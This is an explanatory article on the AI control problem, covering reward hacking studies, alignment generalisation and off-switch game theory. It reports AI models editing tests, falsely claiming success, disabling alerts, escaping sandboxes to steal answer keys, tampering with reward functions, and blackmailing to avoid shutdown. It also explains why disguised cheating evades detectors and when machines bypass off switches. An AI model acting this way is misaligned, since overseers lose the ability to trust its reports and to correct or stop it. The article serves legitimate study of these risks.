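# The AI control problem and the governance of AI systems that pursue unintended objectives

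## What is the AI control problem?

The AI control problem is how to ensure that people can direct, correct and stop an AI system, including one more capable than they are. For decades it mostly concerned machines that did not exist yet, but it now comes up in ordinary software work, where AI systems write and run code with little supervision.

Programmers check their code with tests, short scripts that run a program and compare what it does with what it should do. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from standard collections and changed the tests to contradict the tasks' written descriptions, so no correct program could pass. The instructions told each AI model to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was faulty, and, in capital letters, not to modify the tests. In one task, from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, a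 test asserted that two values were different objects, when in correct code they are the same object. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion so that the test would pass and added a comment about how Python classes behave.

The comment was broadly right, and the edit corrected a test that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, so the problem was not a lack of programming skill. The model did not follow a clear instruction about what to leave alone, or another about what to do if it found a fault.

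Sonnet 3.7 is a generative AI model. Such models learn from large bodies of data to produce text, code, images or actions, and they underlie today's chatbots. In the experiment, Sonnet 3.7 worked as an AI agent, a system that receives a goal and tools and takes many steps towards the goal with little human direction. An AI system is aligned when it pursues the objectives that the people responsible for it intend, and misaligned when it pursues others. The people in this experiment wanted working code and a report of any faulty test, but the model's output served a different objective, passing the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not want. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a hazard of training, in which models settle on unintended solutions that score well.

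Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. One edited test is far from that, because the researchers could read every step, restore the file and end the run whenever they liked. As in more serious cases, though, the agent acted on its own against an instruction it had received.

This behaviour was very common in that experiment, but the researchers had built the tasks to have no legitimate solution. On realistic tasks with one altered test value, five leading models of 2025 passed between 39 and 76 percent of the time, each time by violating the task description. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) instead gave three commercial coding agents 145 problems with sound tests and full freedom to edit the test files. Only Google's agent tampered with the testing script, once, and its solution was correct anyway. It also deleted the script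 in a few runs after passing, apparently to tidy up. On nine further problems where the tests rejected valid answers, all three agents sometimes wrote the expected answers straight into their code.

Real use looks more like the second study than the first. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions. They found severe cases of agents weakening review or monitoring without permission in around 2 percent of sessions, and severe misreporting of success in a similar share. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then declared the tests converted. Cheating rates differ widely among the newest models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives figures from the security startup Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8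 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, and several competitors in at least 10 percent. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour, but none has yet eliminated it.

### Whose intention?

The definition of alignment depends on "the responsible people", who do not always want the same thing. At least three parties have intentions for an AI system in use: the user, who gives it a task; the developer, who trains it and sets its limits; and the public, who live with the results and express their intentions mainly through law.

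Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and the chatbot refuses because its developer trained it to turn down such requests. To the user, the system has disobeyed, but it has worked as the developer intended, and most of the public would side with the developer. If the user then finds a wording that gets around the training (a "jailbreak"), the model does what the user wants and departs from what the developer wants. The user and developer can also agree with each other against everyone else. If a criminal group trains a model to write convincing scam messages and then uses it for that, the model is well aligned by the group's own standard.

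The edited test differs from all of these because it is hard to find anyone who wanted it. The task called for reporting the fault, and Anthropic, which helped fund the study, had nothing to gain from a model that ignores instructions.

Even a single person's instructions can differ from what that person wants. *ImpossibleBench* tests how models handle this by varying the wording of their instructions. The loosest version told the model to follow the description and also to pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest told it to stop at a faulty test and say so. On one set of simpler tasks, switching from the loosest to the strictest wording reduced the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 92 percent to 1 percent. Much of what looks like disobedience was therefore a poor guess at which of two conflicting demands mattered more. Poor guessing doesn't explain all of it, because OpenAI's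 o3 still cheated in 33 percent of cases under the strictest wording, which left little to guess.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control is relative in the same way, because one group can be in control of a situation in which another group has lost it. A claim that a system is aligned or under control is incomplete unless it specifies whom the system is aligned with or who controls it. Technical writing tends to use the developer's intention as the standard. This is reasonable for an engineer, but it leaves open whether the public would accept that intention, which alignment research cannot settle.

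### From Wiener to Russell

People predicted that machines would take over before there was a computer industry. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler did so, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to "take control" at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was the first to explain the difficulty in terms an engineer would still recognise.

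In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. He used checkers programs as a counterexample. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such programs could beat the people who had written them, using tactics and even strategic judgements that the programmers had not foreseen. People might in principle come to understand any machine's behaviour, but a fast machine could finish its task long before they did.

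For Wiener, control therefore required both the power to intervene and the information to know when. He compared a person without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could stop it at any time, but he goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

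The other half of Wiener's argument concerned the machine's purpose. He pointed to old stories of wishes that come true too literally, such as the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns. He then gave a Cold War version. Programmers could not train a machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to train it on a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. The edited test is a harmless example of the same problem. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

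The condition in that sentence matters because a wrong purpose is tolerable while people can still notice it and step in. Wiener doubted that they could count on this for long, and he explained why by comparison with slavery. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

Five years later the British mathematician I. J. Good considered what would happen if machines became better than people at designing machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention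 people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. This is circular, because people could trust that advice only if the machine were already docile, and Good's short clause leaves out how to make it so.

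The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the control problem its name. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, he distinguished it from an older problem. A sponsor who pays developers to build something has to make sure they act in the sponsor's interest, and contracts, audits and courts exist for that purpose. The control problem arises between the developers and the system they build, where those institutions do not help. Bostrom divided the possible remedies into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by keeping it on an isolated computer, weakening it, or fitting it with tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals so that it does not try to do harm. He regarded capability control as a temporary supplement to motivation selection,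 since a sufficiently capable system would probably find a way around its restraints.

Wiener had already identified both remedies, the power to intervene and the choice of purpose. Bostrom added a reason to rely mainly on the choice of purpose. If Good was right about machines improving machines, people would lose the power to intervene, perhaps quickly.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that the standard way of building AI reliably leads machines to pursue the wrong purposes. Developers give a machine a fixed objective and have it pursue that objective as well as it can. People cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective will be wrong somewhere, and a more capable machine will do more damage pursuing it. A machine that treats its objective as certain also has a reason to resist being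 switched off, because it cannot achieve the objective while it is off.

Russell proposed machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that it was about to do something unwanted, so it would have a reason to allow the switch-off. The argument depends heavily on this uncertainty, because the machine has less reason to defer once it becomes confident, rightly or wrongly, that it knows what people want.

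Generative AI also does not fit Russell's diagnosis perfectly, because nobody writes a fixed objective into a chatbot. Instead, developers reinforce outputs that score well on some measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that most of these measures are stand-ins for what people care about. Passing tests stands in for working code, for example, and user ratings stand in for helpful conversation. Wiener's worry that a machine would be given an imitation of the intended purpose now applies to these measures.

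### How alignment and control differ

Alignment concerns the objectives an AI system pursues, and control concerns what people can do about the system. Writers often treat them as one topic because they usually occur together, but either can be discussed without the other.

An aligned system pursues what the people responsible for it intend, so it stays controllable as long as they intend to be able to correct it and switch it off. Suppose a medical system's only objective is to save as many patients as possible, and its operators are about to change its settings in a way that it calculates will cause more deaths. The objective gives it no reason to let them, because its designers specified a good outcome but left out their ability to correct the system if they were wrong about that outcome.

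A misaligned system might still be contained. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, models could no longer pass by editing them, even if they were inclined to, and they kept most of their ability on legitimate tasks. This worked well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing the tests, but less well on models that used other methods. In one run, where a test required a single value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 wrote a new kind of value that counts as equal to any text, which doesn't require editing the test file. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made the models worse at legitimate tasks.

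The experiment is small, but it illustrates the usual trade-offs. Containment blocks only the escape routes that somebody thought of, and tighter containment makes the system less useful. Alignment would make containment unnecessary if people could be sure they had achieved it. Confusingly, "AI control" is also the name of a research programme on getting useful work safely out of models that their developers do not trust.

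### From "the control problem" to "loss of control"

Bostrom's "control problem" is one that designers must solve before a superintelligent machine exists. Governments and companies now talk more often about "loss of control", which is a possible event, so an organisation can assess, monitor and report it. Chin and colleagues trace the newer phrase through academic papers, government discussion and the safety policies of AI companies. In its policy, Elon Musk's company xAI treated loss of control as one of two major categories of AI risk, alongside malicious use. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, reviews its models for this risk whenever their performance improves substantially.

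The new phrase also covers systems that are not superintelligent. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test. The following month, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported on a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. People could describe both as failures of control without taking any view on an intelligence explosion.

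The term "loss of control" has no settled meaning. Official definitions differ over how severe and how lasting the loss must be. Chin and colleagues make a more basic objection, that most authors discuss the loss of control without first saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that view, the usual definitions are too narrow because they cover only people's control over an AI system. AI systems that never gained control of anything could still cause disruption that made people lose control over things they care about, such as a reliable food supply. This definition is a useful correction to the picture of a single machine seizing power, but it is very broad. Chin and colleagues themselves say that the potential for loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time, and a regulator who adopted their definition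 would still have to decide which losses call for action.

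## How does an AI system come to pursue an objective nobody intended?

The developers of a generative AI model write a training procedure that adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure. Whatever objectives the finished model pursues result from that adjustment. No programmer at Anthropic told Claude to edit failing tests, for example. Developers learn what a model's objectives are mostly by watching what it does, and an unintended objective can enter at every stage.

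### Learning from human text

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, most of it written by people. To predict well, it has to capture how many kinds of people write and behave, including nurses and swindlers. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations so that it reliably produces one of the many characters it could imitate, a helpful assistant.

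Under Anthropic's *persona selection model*, human-like behaviour is roughly the default outcome of this process. Claude once told the company's staff that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie, though its developers presumably never meant to teach it to say such things.

The pre-training text also includes a good deal of science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced a failure of Anthropic's own models to these stories. In fictional workplace scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. The researchers considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour and concluded that it mostly had not. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools, so it did not cover situations in which an agent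 had access to a company's email. In those situations, the model did what its pre-training suggested an AI would do in such a story.

Two of their results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training had changed the Claude character and not the whole model. Further training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

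Fine-tuning can also bring out the wrong character in a model. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) recounts how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to do one bad thing, write insecure code. The model then sometimes gave vicious advice on unrelated subjects, and it named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. When some of the same researchers taught a model nineteenth-century bird names, it also expressed nineteenth-century opinions about women.

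### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning comes next. In a common version, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt gets a numerical score. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The scores may come from people's ratings, a second model that imitates those ratings, or an automatic check such as a set of tests. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the process as selection, in which a training loop runs many instances of a model, keeps those whose actions earned a reward and drops the rest.

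The procedure cannot tell which part of a high-scoring attempt earned the score, so everything else in the attempt becomes more likely along with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how this happens and arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. For a trait that shows in the output itself, it reduces to

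ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where T is the average level of the trait, s is how much of it a given output shows, and ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies that output's probability. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a model's answers contain flattery, and that a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the rest by 0.8. Flattery then rises from 50 to 60 percent of answers, although no one rewarded flattery. All that matters is that it tended to appear in answers that scored well. In the researchers' simulations, a trait that no output showed at the start could not spread, however well it would have paid.

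Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related method for measuring which training pressures make a misaligned trait more common. Until recently, arguments about this were mostly qualitative.

### Four different faults

At least four distinct things can go wrong at this stage, and they need different fixes. People often call all of them "reward hacking."

A badly specified objective leaves out something its designers care about, so a system can meet it in full and still do harm. *Alignment by Socialization* describes a sandbox, an isolated test environment, whose automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. The agent is therefore rewarded for completing the task even when any sensible person would want it to stop. An agent that practised clearing disk space there would get full marks for deleting a company's only backups. The designers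 can fix this by rewriting the objective, but that is hard because they have to think of the backups beforehand.

A single instruction can introduce the same fault after training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) mentions a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

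In reward hacking, an AI system exploits a flaw in the check used to score a task, even though the designers may have described the task itself well. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, deliberately produced this behaviour in a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models. They trained it on 80 of the company's own training environments (sets of tasks with their tools and scorer) that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, which they called Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to steal the answer key. The original model never made an unauthorised attack.

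Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, the code that calculates its score. This is worse than stealing answers, which gets a bad result past a scorer that otherwise works. After tampering, the score no longer measures anything, so developers cannot use it to judge whether their repairs have helped. They therefore have to keep the scorer somewhere the model cannot access.

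The remaining fault can occur even when the scoring is flawless, because a model may learn a goal that fits its training cases but carries over wrongly to new ones. Soubki and colleagues gave a small model multiple-choice sums, each with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right half the time or more, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. With four options, trusting a hint that is right half the time beats guessing, so a model that is weak at arithmetic gains by following it. A better scorer would not have helped, because the scorer made no mistakes. The researchers would have had to change the training cases so that the hints were wrong more often.

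### When cheating pays

A small calculation shows why reward hacking is so hard to train away. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose honest coding passes 60 percent of tasks and earns 1 for each pass, so its average reward is 0.6. Cheating passes 90 percent, but each attempt to cheat carries a chance c of detection, and a caught cheat earns minus 1 whether or not it would have passed. The average reward for cheating is then

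0.9(1 − c) − c = 0.9 − 1.9c

which exceeds 0.6 as long as c is below 0.3 / 1.9, or about 16 percent. A developer who catches one cheat in ten is still, on average, training the model to cheat.

Broken tasks make reward hacking much worse. If no honest solution can pass, honest work earns no reward, and cheating remains the better strategy until the developer catches 47 percent of it. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*, a Japanese trade report on an August 2026 company statement, Anthropic found reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. In February it had discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking.

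A developer can respond by penalising cheating more heavily, but any detector will catch some kinds of cheat more often than others. It might, for example, catch 40 percent of crude cheats, such as deleting a test, and 5 percent of well-disguised ones.

| Strategy | Chance of detection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest coding | none | 0.60 |
| Crude cheating | 40% | 0.14 |
| Disguised cheating | 5% | 0.81 |

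The penalty works on crude cheating, which now earns far less reward than honesty. But disguised cheating still earns the most, so training shifts the model towards concealment even though nobody rewarded concealment directly. The developer sees fewer caught cheats, which looks like success. Raising the penalty for a caught cheat from 1 to 10 would lower the threshold from 16 percent to about 3 percent, but a cheat that the detector never catches would still earn more than honesty, however large the penalty.

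There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, according to Rob Wiblin's summary of a point made by Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wiblin introduced Christiano's 2026 Hinton Lectures.

What developers tell a model about cheating during training also affects what it learns. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model also became deceptive, and when researchers asked for help with their safety study, it built a deliberately weak tool. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating during training made this spread worse, while prompts that allowed it greatly reduced the spread. The proposed explanation is that a model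 that cheats with permission learns only to cheat, while one that cheats despite a prohibition also learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up the study at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, whose title suggests that the full effect should not be expected everywhere.

### Why greater capability does not cure the fault

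Some faults, including the Slack misreading, probably shrink as models become more capable and better understand what people mean. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, who thinks that pre-training on human text already gives models a fairly good grasp of human values. He believes developers can correct the remaining failures step by step, because new models improve gradually and no single failure is fatal.

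An AI system can understand human values and still pursue something else if training rewarded it. In one simulation, Hacker-Opus was told that only certain targets were in scope, but it described a system outside that scope as real and attacked it anyway. Its written reasoning showed that it was trying to get a high score. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds more generally that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

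In the worked example, if a more capable model could pass 80 percent of tasks honestly instead of 60, cheating would stop being worthwhile once the developer caught about 5 percent of it. But a more capable model is also better at finding loopholes and hiding its use of them, and developers move on to harder tasks once the model has nothing left to learn from easy ones. Cheating may also be getting harder to detect. Developers catch many cheats by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

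The low cheating rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models show that more capable models do not necessarily cheat more. Even a low rate can mean a lot of cheating, because agents encounter such opportunities many times a day in ordinary work, according to Gray Swan's comments to TechRadar. An agent that cheats at 0.8 percent of opportunities and encounters a hundred a day would cheat on more than half of days.

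Capability also affects how a system pursues its goal. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because some things are useful for nearly any goal. Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* lists several, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, had suggested that a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis might take over the world's computers to get enough processing power. It would not need to want power for its own sake. Staying in operation is also useful for nearly any goal, which is the reason Russell gave for a machine to resist its off switch.

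The argument that AI systems tend to acquire resources applies only to a system that can plan well and has a goal large enough to make acquiring them worthwhile. A machine told to fetch one cup of coffee has very little reason to acquire anything. Developers may also be able to train against this tendency.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Qi and colleagues found no sign that Hacker-Opus sought to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the task in hand, even though it would attack other companies' computers to finish that task. But Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, noted that the agents worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to them. AI systems seem to start seeking resources well before they seek survival, perhaps because a short task can require more computing power or access but rarely requires the system to keep running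 for longer.

### Do AI agents have goals at all?

An essay in Social Europe objects that current AI systems have no goals of their own. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and tests for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The essay argues that the agents in the Hugging Face incident failed this test completely. Many of their tasks were impossible, and a real agent would have questioned them or left, but these agents broke out of their containment only because they were trying to complete them.

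People also carry out absurd orders, but the essay argues that they have to overcome something to do so, such as judgement or discomfort, and that an AI agent has nothing to overcome. Some of the agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. The essay attributes this to chance, because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others.

That last step is weak, because people's behaviour also varies from day to day and nobody concludes that they have no values. But the essay is right that the incident can be explained without supposing that an AI system invented a purpose from nothing, and instrumental convergence doesn't require that either. The essay compares the incident to Bostrom's story of a machine that destroys humanity while following its instructions to make more paperclips. People who deny that AI systems have goals can therefore expect much the same behaviour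 as people who fear those goals.

On governance, the essay concludes that responsibility always lies with the people who set a system's goals and operating conditions. Its concern is that talk of real agency would excuse them. Real agency wouldn't automatically do so, since employers answer for employees who have goals of their own, but the risk is reasonable to guard against.

Nobody instructed Hacker-Opus to satisfy graders at any cost, or the small arithmetic model to agree with hints. Those tendencies came from training, and a customer who later types in a task cannot see or remove them. A law based only on the instructions given to an agent would not account for these tendencies and might blame the customer. If the "conditions" in the essay's principle include the training environments and the scoring, much of the duty falls on the developer. Legislators can also write rules about conduct,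 such as whether an agent left the systems it had permission to use, and these would apply whichever side is right about goals.

### How far alignment training carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so much depends on whether good behaviour learned in some situations carries over to others. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with fictional scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so 22 percent of the time.

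The first and most direct remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant behaved well in a very similar situation. This reduced the rate only to 15 percent. Training was much more effective when the example answers also included reasoning about ethics and values, which reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

A very different set of examples, in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, worked at least as well. With 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of this material, the researchers got a misbehaviour rate of about 1 percent, the same as with 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate was 19 percent when they left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

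The advice examples also improved behaviour in a separate, broader audit. This is better evidence than a good score on the original test, because a test is no longer a reliable measure once a developer has trained the model on it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the blackmail scenario, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

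Earlier training affects what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they were meant to behave, then put them through identical alignment training, and found that the models could end up with different values. Kutasov and colleagues found that training one model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and that such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. They do not claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

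Seven months later Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models), still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training carried over badly. They found some methods that do better, mostly on older and smaller models, but Lindsey's remark suggests that these have not solved the problem in newer ones.

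Researchers can also easily miss that a model is aligned only in some settings. In the 2025 Anthropic study, later training on human feedback made the cheating model behave well in chat but not in programming. Hacker-Opus seemed aligned whenever there was no visible grader, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. According to Astral Codex Ten, it would give way on such requests once researchers added a grader and told it that it would be graded. Evans's insecure-code model also misbehaved in some ordinary conversations unrelated to code or grading. A fault confined to graded work does less harm to ordinary users, but ordinary safety tests are much less likely to find it.

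Testers face a version of the same difficulty. OpenAI says a central research question is how well its own alignment measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations. Models that often tailor their behavior to what they think a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although OpenAI had expected models to behave better when they suspected a test. The tests still helped to rank models, since those that scored better generally behaved better in use, but they gave inaccurate estimates of how often a given model would misbehave.

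Unintended objectives arise during pre-training and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic is now working on both stages. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that the company has delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security, and is revising its pre-training data and reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment.

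## Can people control a system more capable than they are?

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is easy to switch off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, explains that it does not know people could shut it down and has no way to stop them. But if an agent knows about its off switch and can tamper with it, whether it shuts down depends partly on its own objectives. Training can produce unintended objectives, so developers need a switch that works even when an agent has them.

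Some theorists look for conditions under which a very capable machine would let people stop it, while others try to prove that nobody can fully control such a machine.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives a mathematical version of his argument that an uncertain machine would accept being switched off. It describes a robot that is considering one action and has three options. The robot can act at once, bypassing human oversight. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can propose the action and wait while a person either approves it or presses the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what the action is worth to her. She knows its worth, although she could not have written it down in advance.

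Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, she lets the good action through and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot therefore defers, even though it is 90 percent sure that the action is good. It does so because the person knows something it does not, so it needs no built-in rule of obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

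The result holds only if the person's decision depends on what the action is worth. If the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

Real people make mistakes. Say the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, blocking a good action or approving a bad one. Using the formula for fallible overseers in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), deferring is now worth

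0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only while e is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. If the overseer is less reliable than that, the robot does better to act without asking, and in this model the person is better off too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where people would not want the toddler to be able to switch the car off.

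The 18 percent is not a constant. It depends on how confident the robot is, as the same calculation shows for other probabilities.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which it still defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

This is a problem for anyone trying to supervise a system more capable than they are. Such a system would probably be more confident about its proposals, often with good reason, which would reduce the tolerance for human error. Its overseers would probably also find those proposals harder to judge, and so make more errors.

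That would matter less if the robot's confidence were always justified. But suppose it puts the chance of a good outcome at 99 percent when the true figure is 70 percent, and its overseer errs 5 percent of the time. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and asking about 9.4, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 1 and asking 6.35. The robot's error leads it to bypass the off switch, which people want mainly for cases in which the machine is wrong.

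Designers could make the robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. They also concluded that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct.

### Objections to the game

The off-switch result closely resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information can never make a decision-maker foreseeably worse off. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the theorem holds only for agents that maximise expected value and are certain to update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so real machines will at best approximate it. Designers may also want a cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such a machine sometimes prefers not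 to learn more, because new evidence could mislead it. This caution could therefore make it less willing to consult people.

Neth's other objection is that the machine may misread the answer. For example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Because asking gains so little, Rob does better to book without asking if a noisy phone line would make him confuse yes and no in more than about 1.2 percent of cases.

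Both parties in the original game also have a simple relationship to the facts, since the person knows everything the robot knows and more. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files from a person's computer. Only she knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

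| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which earns an average of 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the older code can at worst fail harmlessly. Under this best arrangement, the assistant acts without asking her half the time, even though it shares her goals and she makes no mistakes with the information she has.

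Sharing information solves this problem if either side can tell the other everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, made the assistant defer less. A system more capable than its overseers would usually know a great deal that they did not, and they might be unable to absorb a full account. They would also have trouble telling whether an assistant had bypassed them for good reasons or because it was misaligned.

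Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted another gap in their game, which is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A machine that could learn the same thing elsewhere, for example by reading Alice's old emails, might disable the switch, get that information and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a result by Smitha Milli, Russell and others that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine that acts on its model of what they want can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. Customers might therefore prefer to buy the machine that is less obedient.

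Unlike all these arguments, Thornley's theorems do not assume that the machine is trying to do what is best for the person. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to keep it that way, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. An agent must also care about the future to carry out long projects, but the more it cares, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later.

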